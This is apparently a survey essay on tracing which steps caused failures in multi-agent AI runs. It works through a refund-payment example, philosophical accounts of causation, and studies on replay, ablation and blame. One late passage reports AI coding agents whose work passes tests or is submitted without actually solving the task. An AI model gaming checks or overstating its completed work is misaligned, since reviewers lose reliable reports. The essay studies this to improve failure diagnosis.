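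Removing the restriction requires many more replays. A run of 66 steps has 2,145 pairs, so testing every step and every pair five times, along with the unedited run, would take 11,060 replays. These would still miss a failure in which three approvers each released the order, since that requires three corrections, and there are 45,760 sets of three. The list of minimal repairs can also become very long. If a run contains ten separate pairs of faults, and each pair is enough to make it fail, then every minimal repair corrects one fault from each pair, and there are 1,024 ways to choose them. Bertossi and Salimi note the same rapid growth in databases, where deciding whether a given record is a cause can still be fast. Their method is fast because it reads the sufficient sets directly from the database's rules, and nobody has written such rules for a team of language models.

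### One cause or two?

Finding {B, C} leaves open whether each approval caused the failure or only the two together did. Schaffer discusses the same question about two vandals whose rocks hit a window at the same moment. *Individualists* hold that each throw was a cause, while *collectivists* hold that only the two together were. He reports that philosophers such as J. L. Mackie and David Lewis found their intuitions unclear and sided with the collectivists because their theories favoured that view.

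The simplest argument for collectivism is that the window's breaking depends on the two throws together and not on either one alone. Hugh Mellor added that a cause should make its effect more likely. Once one accurate rock is on its way, the window is certain to break, so the other rock doesn't make that any more likely. Louis Loeb thought the answer depended on the case. If two assassins each fire a fatal shot at the same time, he found it unclear whether either one killed the victim. But if someone remembers a name just as a friend whispers it, he thought they had clearly remembered it.

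Schaffer replies to Mellor that some causes even lower the probability of their effects. For example, a vandal with a weak arm might throw at a window and so stop a much stronger but hesitant vandal from throwing. The weak throw made the window less likely to break, but it still broke the window. Schaffer replies to Loeb that an unclear intuition about the assassins is no evidence for either side.

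One of Schaffer's own arguments is that each throw has the features we expect of a cause. Anyone who knows about the throw can predict that the window will break, the throw explains why it broke, a harder throw would have broken it more violently, and a court would blame the thrower. Most of this also applies to the approvals. Knowing that the first approver passed a €400 order is enough to predict and explain the payment. However, changing the first approval alone could not have changed the payment's amount or timing, because the sender waits for both verdicts. The argument from blame is also weaker here than it looks. It infers causation from responsibility, but an approver can deserve blame for a careless check whether or not the check made any difference.

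Schaffer's argument about powers is better. If neither rock did anything to the window by itself, it is hard to see how the two together could have broken it. Likewise, each approval has the power to release an order under the shop's rule, and the two together have no additional power. Schaffer also points to the uninterrupted process that runs from each throw to the window. This is close to what Hall calls production, so it covers the approvals only if they were messages that prompted the payment.

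Halpern and Pearl consider a third answer, that the cause was one arsonist *or* the other dropping a match, since the forest would have survived if neither had. They set it aside because they think that once all the facts are known, "A or B caused it" can only mean that A caused it or that B did.

The collectivist answer gives little help to somebody who has to assign responsibility. Schaffer quotes the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, who points out that calling all the agencies together the cause does not solve the problem in law. Unless they acted in concert, a court has to establish each one's responsibility separately. The same holds for the approvers, since each had the purchase record and should have noticed the error.

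Schaffer suspects that some of the disagreement comes from how people describe the cases. People tend to think of nine causes when told about nine riflemen, but only one when told about a firing squad. With replay, the description can also change the result. If the software logs the two approvals as a single step called "review", one edit can turn both into refusals, and the run succeeds. The review is fixable, although neither approval was when the log listed them separately. When replaying single steps finds nothing, an engineer could therefore group the steps that do the same job and edit each group as a whole, which takes far fewer replays than trying every pair.

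## When one fault cuts off another

Both approvals in the refund run take effect, because the sender waits for both verdicts before paying. In other cases, one fault can stop another from taking effect. Suppose two assassins take aim at a dictator, having agreed that only one of them will shoot. The first fires and kills him, and the second holds fire on seeing her pull the trigger. If the first hadn't fired, the second would have, so the dictator's death does not depend on whether the first fired. Yet the first assassin clearly killed him. In *preemption*, one event brings about an outcome and thereby cuts off another that would have brought it about.

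The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows Lewis in distinguishing two forms of preemption. The assassins are a case of *early* preemption, because the second assassin's attempt stops before the first one's bullet arrives. In Hall's example of *late* preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock then flies through the place where the bottle stood, and it fails to break the bottle only because the bottle has already shattered.

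Lewis's chains of dependence correctly count the first assassin as a cause of the death. The death depends on the bullet in flight, since the second assassin has given up by then, and the bullet depends on the first assassin. The approach fails in Suzy's case because the bottle would have shattered even if her rock had vanished in mid-air.

The but-for test counts neither candidate as a cause in preemption, just as in overdetermination. But people who disagree about whether each of two simultaneous rocks is a cause mostly agree that Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy's did not, so the test misses a difference between the two throws.

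### The approval nobody read

Now change the refund run so that the sender no longer waits. The first approval arrives and the €400 goes out. The second approver also wrongly approves the order, but the sender never reads this approval because the money has already gone. Had the first approver refused, the sender would have waited for the second verdict. Two new variables record which approval the sender used:

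- U1 = B: the sender uses the first approval if there is one.
- U2 = C and not U1: the sender uses the second approval only if it has not used the first.
- D = U1 or U2: the sender pays if it has used either approval.
- Failure = A and D.

In the recorded run, every variable is 1 except U2.

| Change | Approval used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | First | Failure |
| The first approver refuses | Second | Failure |
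| The second approver refuses | First | Failure |
| Both approvers refuse | Neither | Success |
| The first approver refuses, and the second approval stays unused | Neither | Success |
| The second approver refuses, and the second approval stays unused | First | Failure |

Correcting B alone doesn't prevent the failure, because the sender then uses the second approval and pays €400 a little later. B is still a cause under Halpern's 2015 definition, as the fifth row shows. U2 was actually 0, so we can hold it at 0 in a witness, and the failure then depends on B. B is therefore a cause by itself, whereas it was only part of a cause when the sender waited for both approvals.

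No witness makes C a cause. Changing C can affect only U2, which is already 0, and the first approval still releases the money. Changing B and C together does prevent the failure, but changing B alone is enough, and the definition excludes causes with unnecessary parts. The second approval is therefore not part of a cause either.

The verdict depends on U1 and U2. Halpern and Pearl point out that a model with variables only for the two throws and the bottle cannot distinguish rocks that hit together from one that arrives first. Replay has the same limitation if the researcher looks only at success and failure. Whichever of the faults A, B and C one corrects, alone or together, the run with the impatient sender has the same outcome as the run with the patient one, and the minimal repair sets are {A} and {B, C} in both. Even replaying every combination of corrections would therefore not show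 whether the second approver's mistake contributed to the loss. The sufficient sets are also the same, so a NESS test that only looks for sufficient sets of faults would count C as a cause. Rejecting C requires tracing the steps in between, which show that the second approval never released anything.

The equations also cannot prove that preemption took place. They are equivalent to those for the patient sender when the software recorded only whether the second approval had released an order without the first. In that case the software's logging made the two approvals look different, whereas here the sender did treat them differently. Dyrkolbotn proposes that "preemption requires proof". An event that would have been a cause without the others should count as one unless something in the run, other than the rival causes themselves, shows that it was blocked. A log entry showing that the sender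 never opened the second approval would be such proof. If the sender is a language model with both approvals in its prompt, there may be no such entry, and the investigator should then presume that both approvals contributed.

### When the backup takes over

Any method that lets the agents carry on freely after an edit has difficulty with preemption. *CausalFlow* cites Halpern and Pearl as an inspiration, but it holds nothing fixed after an edit. If it corrects the first approval, the sender uses the second, so the first scores 0 even though it was the true cause. The second also scores 0, so the score cannot distinguish them. Shah's software has the same difficulty, and neither of the artificial models he tested it on contained a backup.

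In early preemption, a replay can fail because of a mistake that nobody made in the recorded run. Suppose the first approval removes the order from the second approver's queue, so the second approver never sees it and does nothing wrong. In a replay where the first approver refuses, the order stays in the queue, and the second approver approves it after a careless check. An engineer who concluded from this replay that the first approval was harmless would be relying on an error that happened only in the replay.

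Lewis's chains suggest a way around this. The engineer can run a second replay, starting after the order has left the queue, and withdraw the order's release. No money goes out, so the payment depended on the release, and the release depended on the first approval. This doesn't work for the impatient sender, because the second approval would still arrive and release the money.

In *From Concepts to Actual Causes*, Ko (2026) discusses the same problem for robots controlled by a single large neural network. He calls a fault *persistent* if freezing the robot's later reactions reveals it as a cause but repairing it alone would not prevent the failure. In his example, a simulated robot drives at 1 metre per second towards a person 2 metres away, and the run fails if the robot comes within 0.3 metres of the person. Detecting the person should trigger braking, but a component called the suppressor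 blocks this while the robot has a task. Another component, the drive, speeds the robot up whenever it falls below its set speed. In the original run the suppressor is always on, so the robot never slows down, the drive never has to speed it up, and the robot gets too close after 1.7 seconds.

Switching the suppressor off for the first moment only delays this by 0.1 seconds. Switching it off throughout lets the robot brake, but then the drive pushes against the brakes. The robot settles at half a metre per second and gets too close after 3.3 seconds. It keeps its distance only if the drive also stays at zero, its value in the original run. Ko concludes that the suppressor caused the failure, that the drive was its backup, and that a repair has to deal with both. The drive had not yet done anything in the original run, though an engineer might well call it a second fault because it would have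 worked against any braking.

Ko tested only this toy example, not real robot models, and he built it so that the right answer was known in advance. He argues that current methods for studying the inside of such networks would miss persistent faults because they set in advance what to freeze. He proposes searching for the right components to freeze in each incident, and assumes a simulator that can replay the incident exactly. Among the problems he leaves open are how to search millions of components and how to check the answer when nobody planted the fault.

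### The trouble with freezing

Ko acknowledges that freezing the backup forces a combination the robot's own control system would never produce, in which the robot is slowed but its drive stays idle. He thinks such verdicts become weaker as the replay drifts from the original run. Dyrkolbotn makes the same objection to the standard treatment of Suzy and Billy. Billy's aim is perfect in the model, so its equations rule out a world where he throws, Suzy doesn't and his rock still misses. In the refund run, the frozen replay needs a sender that ignores the only approval it has. If the sender is a language model, no one knows what it would do next after being forced to ignore that approval.

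Freezing can also turn harmless events into causes. Halpern discusses an engineer who flips a railway switch, sending a train down the right-hand track. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train would have arrived either way. But if the model records which track the train used, one can undo the flip while holding fixed that the train did not use the left track. The train then doesn't arrive, so the flip counts as a cause of the arrival. Halpern would set this witness aside because a train that does not follow the switch is less normal than what actually happened.

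That reply seems to rule out the refund witness too, since a sender that ignores a valid approval is also less normal than what happened. Perhaps the cases differ because an open left-hand track is normal on a railway, but a second wrong approval is not normal in a shop. If so, the verdict on the first approver depends partly on a view about how approvers should behave, and not only on how the order was released.

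An investigator can often avoid freezing altogether. Dyrkolbotn treats the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle as the evidence that he did not contribute. A log showing which approval the sender opened can provide the same kind of evidence.

Another way is to change a step slightly instead of correcting it. This is the idea behind Lewis's later theory of causation, in which one event influences another if small changes in how the first happens lead to changes in how the second happens. If the first approval carried a different reference number, the payment would carry that number too, but a new number on the second approval would change nothing. An ordinary replay can test this without making the sender do anything odd, and it may help when both approvals are in the prompt and the log doesn't show which one mattered.

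Such a test has to look for one specific mark rather than count any change. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a poison works more slowly on a full stomach. Eating dinner therefore affects when and how the victim dies, but few people would call it a cause of the death. With a language model, almost any edit changes some later wording, so if every change counted, almost every step would be a cause.

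### Backups inside a language model

Researchers studying the inside of language models encountered backups before researchers working on agents did. To find out what a component contributes, they *ablate* it, replacing its output with something uninformative, such as zeros or the output from an unrelated text. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated single layers of a seven-billion-parameter model while it recalled facts. Later layers often compensated, and they restored about 70% of the loss when a middle layer was ablated, where the effect was strongest. McGrath and colleagues asked whether the responsible component is the one that does the work in the intact model or the ones that compensate when it is removed, and suggested Halpern's theory as a way to approach the question. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found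 compensation in several families of models on ordinary text, though it was incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a test much like a witness. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, three components help supply the right name in sentences where one person gives something to another. Removing all three changed the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight known backup components compensated. The researchers measured how much every other component mattered before and after the removal, and ranked the components by the increase. The ranking scored 0.941 at picking out the eight backups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.665. When the researchers removed the three components and also froze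 the selected backups at their original outputs, the preference for the right name fell sharply.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that such backups lie dormant. They gradually weakened an important component's signal in four newer models judging whether statements were true. Of the 81 downstream parts they tested, 68 responded in proportion to the signal, whereas a backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal has fallen past some point. Fifty-two of the 68 were counterweights, whose contribution moved in the opposite direction to the signal at every strength in the tested range. If this holds generally, many apparent backups are always partly counteracting the main component rather than waiting for it to fail. Comparing the model with and without that component cannot distinguish the two cases.

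### Errors that later steps heal

A later step can also stop an early mistake from doing any harm. Suppose the proposer first writes €4,000, notices the error and changes it to €40.0. Another agent then copies the order and drops the decimal point, so the customer gets €400. The €4,000 is the earliest and largest error in the log, but correcting it would not change the outcome, and no witness would make it a cause. Du and Chen's audit system checks whether the effect of a breach reached the outcome, so it should not attribute the failure to the €4,000.

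Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, measured how often agents recover from errors when they answer a question through a series of searches, each building on the last. They planted an error at one search and let the agent continue. In one test, they started from runs by Claude Haiku 4.5 that had ended in the right answer, and either removed the search results, replaced them with irrelevant ones, or added a false or outdated claim. In another, they used two models and two sets of questions, and changed a single fact in otherwise relevant documents. The table gives the share of runs that still ended in the right answer.

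| Planted error | At the first search | At the second search | At the third search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing, irrelevant or misleading results | 82% of 240 | 84% of 224 | 82% of 120 |
| One changed fact | 71% of 311 | 70% of 168 | 27% of 48 |

Most of the planted errors therefore caused no failure. The changed facts appeared in only 60 of the 527 final answers, and another 117 answers were wrong in some other way. The 27% may mean that agents have too little time left to recover from a late error, but all 48 of those cases came from one of the two question sets, and the other test showed no such drop.

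These rates are probably high for errors of this kind. The experimenters altered only what the agent received, not the underlying documents, so the agent could search again and find the correct version. They also didn't replay the runs without a planted error, so nobody knows how many would have failed anyway. Some agents may have corrected the planted error and then failed for an unrelated reason, but the benchmark's answer would still be the planted error.

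Pothuru and colleagues compared ways of locating the error in failed runs. One method scored each search by how much of the right answer its results contained, and it nearly always chose the first search. In the test with missing, irrelevant or misleading results, it was right in 91% of failures when the error was at the first search and in none when it was at the second or third.

Two other methods repaired one search at a time, starting with the first, and stopped once the answer was right. One froze the other search results and generated a new answer. The other let the agent continue freely after the repair. When the changed fact was at the first search, the methods did about equally well, with freezing locating 80 of 91 errors and continuing freely locating 84. When it was at the second search, freezing located 30 of 51 errors and continuing freely located only 7.

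One question asked for the president of the country that had set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with a certain man's country of birth. The agent's first search correctly found that the man was born in Indonesia. The experimenters then replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the second search's results, and the agent never found the president's name. Freezing identified the second search as the source of the error, but carrying on freely identified the first, even though it had gone well. This is probably because carrying on from the first search lets the agent run a new second search, which finds the true fact.

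Freezing everything can miss an early error that has already caused later searches to return bad results. Correcting the error leaves those results in place, so the answer may stay wrong. When results were missing, irrelevant or misleading, freezing located only 51% of the errors at the first search, 25% at the second and 48% at the third. Halpern's definition also allows freezing only some steps, so a researcher could freeze the step that would repair or replace a fault and rerun the steps that carry its effects. But to choose which steps to freeze, the researcher must already know a good deal about how the error spread.

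## Steps that can be fixed although they did nothing wrong

In the original refund run, the sender's payment is a fixable step, although the sender only followed an approved order and was the only agent that made no mistake. Anyone who takes "fixable" to mean "faulty" would wrongly blame the sender.

An edit can rescue a run in several ways:

- **It corrects a mistake.** The proposer writes €40 instead of €400.
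- **It compensates for a mistake made elsewhere.** The sender pays €40 on an order for €400.
- **It supplies information the step never had.** Someone adds the purchase record to the sender's prompt, and the sender notices that the amounts differ.
- **It writes in the answer.** Someone who knows the right result inserts "pay €40, whatever the order says".

A single edit can do several of these things at once. Typing €40 at the sender's step compensates for the proposer's mistake, uses information the sender never had, and supplies the answer directly. A replay records the same success in every case, so its result can't be used to distinguish them.

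The difference between these edits matters when an engineer wants to improve the system and not just fix one run. If the edit corrects a mistake, the engineer can improve the agent that made it. If the edit compensates for a problem elsewhere, a new safeguard may help, and if it supplies missing information, the engineer can give the agent more information. Writing in the answer doesn't help improve the system, because the next customer will be owed a different amount.

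### Which edits should count

Accepting only small edits, as *CausalFlow* does when it ranks the edits that work, would not exclude rescues like the sender's, because the sender's edit removes a single zero, just as the proposer's does. If the shop required both approvals, either approver could also rescue the run by refusing, which would correct a real mistake. Turning an approval into a refusal changes more text than deleting a zero, so a preference for small edits would favour the sender's compensation over the approver's correction.

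Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, set stricter conditions. They train a customer-service agent for food delivery on its own failed conversations. A language model that knows what went wrong proposes the smallest replacement for the agent's first wrong decision, subject to four limits:

- *Locality*: only that decision changes.
- *Feasibility*: the replacement uses only tools and fields available at that point.
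- *Non-anticipation*: hindsight may reveal that the decision was wrong, but the replacement may not be more specific than the agent's information allowed.
- *Compliance*: the replacement follows the policy in force at the time.

In one example, a status tool returned only "not picked up", and the agent told the customer that the food was still being prepared. The replacement message is allowed to drop this unsupported claim, but not to state the order status that became known later.

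These limits correctly rule out blaming the sender. Paying €40 is a local edit, and it is feasible if the payment tool accepts any amount. But it fails non-anticipation because nothing the sender had seen pointed to €40, and it fails compliance because the sender was instructed to pay the amount on the order.

Now suppose the sender has the purchase record and may hold payments that look odd, though nobody has asked it to check. Holding this payment would satisfy all four limits and keep the €400 in the account. But the sender was not necessarily at fault for paying, because it was allowed to hold odd payments but not required to look for them. Jiang and colleagues establish fault without using the limits. They first identify a decision that was unacceptable given the agent's information and policy, and only then look for a replacement.

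Jiang and colleagues also don't require the replacement to rescue the conversation. An independent check confirms only that the replacement would have been an acceptable decision. This is nearly the reverse of *AgenTracer*, which tests for a rescue without checking that the original step was a mistake. Jiang and colleagues' approach seems safer for training. They also set aside failures caused by a faulty tool or policy, so that the model doesn't learn to work around those faults. Over five rounds of training, the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. That result is for the whole system, and nobody has measured how much the four limits contributed.

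Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield (2026), in *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals*, build resource limits, such as limited time, into the causal model. In their example, an alarm sounds too late for a human operator to respond, so the operator doesn't abort and something bad happens. Setting "the operator aborts" to yes in the model prevents the outcome, but the operator never had that option. They argue that attention should shift to whatever made the time so short, such as the speed of the automation.

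They therefore count an alternative as available to an agent only if the agent could have reached it through a sequence of actions. The agent must control the relevant variables and have enough time and other resources. Each action must also pass a "gate", which can depend on what the agent observes and on the organisation's rules.

If the shop's software lets the sender enter any amount, a single action leads to a payment of €40, so the sender's edit meets the definition. The definition requires only that the agent could have acted differently, not that it had any reason to. In the same sense, anyone with access to a safe's keypad could open the safe by happening to enter the right code. A gate that requires the payment to match the order would exclude the edit, but whoever added it would already have decided what the sender should do.

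Accepting only actions that the same agent sometimes takes doesn't help either. A language model in the sender's role might occasionally drop a zero when copying an amount, so it could have paid €40 by making a second mistake that cancelled the first.

### How normal the alternative is

In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) restrict the alternatives in another way. They rank possible situations by how normal they are, where "normal" can refer to what usually happens, what a rule or moral standard requires, or how a device is meant to work. A witness counts only if the situation it describes is at least as normal as what actually happened. If several events pass the test, those with more normal witnesses are better candidates to be called the cause.

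They motivate this partly with an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser. In a philosophy department, administrative assistants may take pens from the receptionist's desk, but professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take one, and the receptionist later has no pen to write down an important message. The problem depended equally on both actions. Yet when people rated their agreement that each person caused the problem, on a scale from −3 to 3, the average was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant. When other researchers repeated the experiment, the gap was less than half as large but still clear.

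This approach gives the verdicts most people would want in the refund case. A sender normally pays the amount on an approved order. Changing its payment to €40 while the order is still for €400 makes the situation less normal than what happened, so the payment doesn't count as a cause. Correcting the proposer's amount makes the situation more normal, so the wrong order still counts as a cause. The approvals do too, because approvers are supposed to refuse wrong orders.

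However, the ranking gives the right answer about the sender only because someone has already decided how a sender should behave. Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that the relevant norm must be identifiable before we judge causation. A norm such as "don't cause problems" would be useless, because we would need to know who caused the problem to tell who had broken the norm. Normality can therefore help us get from a judgment about fault to a judgment about causation, but we have to make the judgment about fault first.

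The different meanings of "normal" can also conflict. Suppose the approvers use a poor language model that approves nearly every wrong order. Their approvals are causes if "normal" means what they should do, since refusing would be more normal, but not if it means what they usually do, since refusing would then be less normal. Under the second meaning, an approver could avoid being a cause by being consistently bad at its job. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a similar case, in which a neighbour who is known to be unreliable has agreed to water someone's flowers. They suspect that the neighbour is no less to blame, but that people may be less inclined to call the neighbour's failure a cause.

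Some philosophers object that causation should not depend on anyone's norms. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations of a causal model are objective once someone has chosen suitable variables, but that picking out actual causes serves practical purposes and need not be objective. They cite a proposal by Hitchcock and Knobe that people name causes largely to identify good targets for correction. This proposal links causes more closely to repairs, but a good target for correction is presumably a place where a change would also help in future runs. Typing €40 at the sender's step would help only in runs where the shop owes €40.

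### Checks that nobody asked for

Suppose the shop also has an auditor, an agent that reviews the accounts once a month and has access to the purchase record. Nobody asked it to check the refund order. If it had checked the order and given a warning, the €400 would have stayed in the account, so the failure depends on the auditor's silence. The log contains no step by the auditor to edit, but a researcher could insert a warning from it, from the agent that manages stock, or from an agent at another company. Any of these warnings would make the run succeed, so each agent's silence would pass the but-for test.

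Philosophers know this problem from cases such as Beebee's (2004), in which Flora usually waters her neighbour's orchids as a favour, but she stops, and they die. The orchids would have lived if she had watered them, or if any other neighbour had, or even someone on the other side of the world who had never heard of them. On a simple counterfactual definition, all of these people's failures to water the orchids are causes. Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016), in *Cause by Omission and Norm*, use the term "selection problem" for the difficulty of explaining why people pick out one omission from all the others.

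A popular answer is that an absence is a cause only if the outcome depends on it and the absence is either unusual or violates a norm. Flora's stopping qualifies because it is unusual for her. A dog owner who ignores his dog's eye infection is a cause of its blindness even if he always neglects the dog, because he has a duty to care for it. What someone could have known matters too. A drug company's failure to warn of a side effect is a cause only if the company knew of the risk or should have. By this standard, the auditor's silence did not cause the wrong refund, because checking the order was not its job. An approver that failed to check would be a cause if it had the purchase record, but not if the shop had given it nothing to check against.

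Beebee agrees that this definition captures how people talk, but she denies that it can describe what causation is, because it would make causal facts depend on human rules and on whose standards one applies. Habits don't provide a clear standard either. If Flora always stops doing favours after about a month, it is unclear whether stopping after thirty days is normal for her. Beebee also considers counting an absence as a cause only if the missing event could easily have happened. She objects that sufficiently negligent people would then cause nothing by their neglect, and that there is no principled way to set the threshold for "easily".

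She herself thinks that absences never cause anything, although they can help explain what happened. On her view, the orchids died because Flora stopped watering them, even though the lack of watering didn't cause their death. This may be enough for a report on a failed run, since an investigator can list a missing check in the explanation, and say whose job it was, without settling whether an absence can be a cause.

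In *Absence and Abnormality*, Vaassen (2022) argues that the norm-based answer also excludes real causes. In some revolvers, a part called the sear holds back the cocked hammer until someone pulls the trigger. The gun then fires because the sear is no longer in the way. The sear's absence is normal, since the sear is designed to release the hammer, but if the absence isn't counted as a cause, the causal chain from trigger to shot has a gap.

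Sarah McGrath's version of the answer avoids this result because its test is whether the missing event would have been a normal way to prevent the outcome. When such a gun is cocked but doesn't fire, it is normally because the sear is holding the hammer. But Vaassen points out that in other revolvers, one pull of the trigger both cocks and releases the hammer. The sear in those revolvers could prevent the shot only by malfunctioning, so McGrath's version fails too.

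Payment software can work like the first kind of revolver, with every order on hold until an approval lifts the hold. In the refund run, it would be normal for there to be no hold after the first approval, but an explanation that left out this absence would break the chain from the approval to the payment. So duty is a sensible way to decide which missing checks to report, but it shouldn't decide which parts of the mechanism count.

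### Messages that never arrived

A message lost on its way to an agent is another kind of absence, and the agent's log may not record it. *CausalLoss-Fin* measures what happens when an analysis can name only the agents' steps as causes. In its simulation, an agent must decide how to handle an order, such as whether to ship it, before knowing for certain that the payment has gone through. The agent relies on four systems, including a payment processor and a bank feed, which receive messages late, twice, out of order or not at all. The agents are fixed programs, so replays are exact and a rescue cannot be due to chance.

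To know the true causes in advance, the study started from cases that a program handled without loss and then planted faults that produced one. It also planted harmless faults as distractors. An earlier version had none, and simply blaming the earliest faulty message was right every time. The 545 episodes fall into four groups:

- In 169, one faulty message caused the loss.
- In 126, two faulty messages caused it together, and repairing either one was enough.
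- In 70, either of two faulty messages was sufficient for the loss, so both needed repair.
- In 180, the messages did no harm, and the program lost money through its own decisions.

The table shows how often each method's top answer was the planted cause. The last column comes from a separate set of 320 episodes and shows what share of the loss due to messages was eliminated by repairing what the method named.

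| Method | One message | Two messages together | Either of two messages | Program's decision | Loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame the last irreversible action | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Blame the earliest late or missing message | 7% | 13% | 53% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Edit only the agent's steps | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Repair messages one at a time | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 82.4% |
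| Rank single changes to steps and messages together | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 82.4% |
| Find the smallest set of messages to repair | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Divide the loss among the messages | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The smallest set of messages to repair is a minimal repair set, although *CausalLoss-Fin* calls it a "minimal sufficient set".

The baseline that attributed $114,383.40 of losses to the programs' decisions edits only the agent's steps. It could never have identified a message as the cause, so its zeros follow from its design, as the paper acknowledges. Its perfect score on the programs' own mistakes shows little, because always blaming the last irreversible action scored the same.

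A compensating edit can put the blame on a step that did nothing wrong. In one example, a program handles an order worth $24.99. The payment goes through, but the message confirming it to the payment processor gets lost. The program checks repeatedly, sees no payment and refers the case to someone else, which leaves the shop $28.00 worse off than it should have been. A method that edits only the program's steps concludes that it should have shipped the goods at the very start, and attributes the full $28.00 loss to that decision. Shipping then would have avoided the loss, but the program had no evidence yet that the money had arrived, so the edit would fail the non-anticipation limit in *CARE*. The method that divides the loss assigns $14.00 to the lost message and $14.00 to messages that reached the bank feed in the wrong order, because repairing either fault would have prevented the loss.

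"Ship sooner" would also be a poor general lesson. Across all the simulated cases, with no planted faults, a program that shipped at the first sign of payment lost $166.60 per case on average, while the program in the example lost $134.15. Message faults reduced the faster-shipping program's losses overall, because the missing message was sometimes one that would have prompted it to ship.

The perfect scores warrant some caution. The methods that repair messages had a complete list of the ways in which deliveries differed from a fault-free schedule, an average of 7.6 per episode, which someone investigating a real failure would seldom have. The method that edits only the agent's steps is a simplified stand-in for software such as Shah's, so its results don't test that software. The study used no language models, so it doesn't show how well any of these methods would work when the agent's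 own behaviour varies.

The 320 episodes also roughly indicate how often faults interact when nobody designed them to. In 27.8% of episodes, the effects of repairing each message alone did not add up to the total effect of the faults. In 5.6%, no single repair reduced the loss, although the messages were responsible for it. These rates depend on how the simulator generates faults, so they are not estimates for real payment systems.

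### Two precedents

Well before anyone replayed AI agents, programmers had seen edits that made a failure disappear without fixing its cause. Automatic program repair tools generate changes to a faulty program and keep one that passes the tests. Suppose a refund program wrongly multiplies every amount by ten, and the only test is an order for €40. A line that returns 40 for that order makes the test pass but leaves the multiplication in place. Researchers call a patch *plausible* if it passes the tests, and *correct* only if the program then does what it should.

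Testing more orders would expose this patch, and trying an edit on several runs with different amounts would expose a hard-coded answer. But more tests cannot always distinguish an edit that compensates for an error from one that corrects it, because two errors that always cancel out will pass every test.

The problem persists with AI agents that write code. Jarmak describes an agent's code change that passes its tests and reaches a reviewer, although the record may not show whether the tests covered the relevant behaviour. She also reports an evaluation of 1,750 runs in which one of four models submitted work every time but, according to an external check, solved the task only 44% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how much of the failed work had passed its own tests, but it does mean that a submission is weak evidence that the task was solved.

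The other precedent comes from research on how language models store facts, which often uses *causal tracing* to locate them. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", one model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. Researchers then restore the original internal values a few layers at a time and measure how much of the probability returns. It seems natural to expect that the layers that restore the answer are also the best ones to edit to change the fact.

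In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing, a method for locating where a model stores a fact, predicts where that fact can be edited. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and changed the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a chosen false answer. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, facts with stronger tracing results were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Edits worked very well at every layer they tried except the last, so a successful edit was little evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

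In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) later found the same problem with a different behaviour. Earlier work had located truthfulness in 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, small components that move information between words. A standard edit to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while the same kind of edit to 16 random heads had much less effect. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit to each set, editing the random heads often worked just as well. Of 24 random heads edited one at a time, five could each make the model about as truthful as retraining much more of it did. The located heads had seemed special largely because the standard edit happened to suit them.

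The layers where causal tracing locates a fact are sometimes a good guide to where an edit will work. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing in two models that generate text by filling in hidden words. In LLaDA, the tracing results and the success of edits had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked in many layers where tracing found little. The paper therefore selects where to edit by testing edits directly, and uses tracing only as evidence of where the model recalls a fact.

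## Degrees of responsibility, and what blame adds

Tests for actual causes give a yes or a no. In the original refund run, the wrong order and both approvals all qualify as causes or parts of causes, although correcting the order alone would have saved the run and correcting only one approval would not. Someone dividing the €360 loss, or choosing which agent to improve first, may want a number that reflects this difference.

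Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed one, the *degree of responsibility*:

- The degree is 0 if the event is not a cause of the outcome.
- Otherwise it is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables whose values must change before the outcome depends on the event.

Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If Mr B beats Mr G by 6–5, any one of his six supporters could have made him lose by voting the other way, so k = 0 and each supporter has degree 1. If he wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before one more switch makes a difference, so k = 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. After a 1001–0 win, each voter's degree would be 1/501.

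In the refund run, the failure depends on the proposer's order with nothing else changed, so the proposer's degree is 1. The failure would depend on either approval only if the other approver refused, which is one change, so each approver's degree is 1/2.

Chockler and Halpern also suggest using the degree to measure how well a system tolerates faults. If three separate checks each stop a wrong payment, each has degree 1/3 for stopping it, and if any two failed, the third would still stop it. A check with degree 1 has no backup. In *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, Chockler (2016) says the degree also matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

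### Dividing up the failure

The *Shapley value* comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides what a group has achieved among its members. To apply it to the refund, we start with all three faults corrected, so that the run succeeds, and then put them back one at a time until it fails. A fault's Shapley value is the share of all possible orders in which that fault is the one that makes the run fail.

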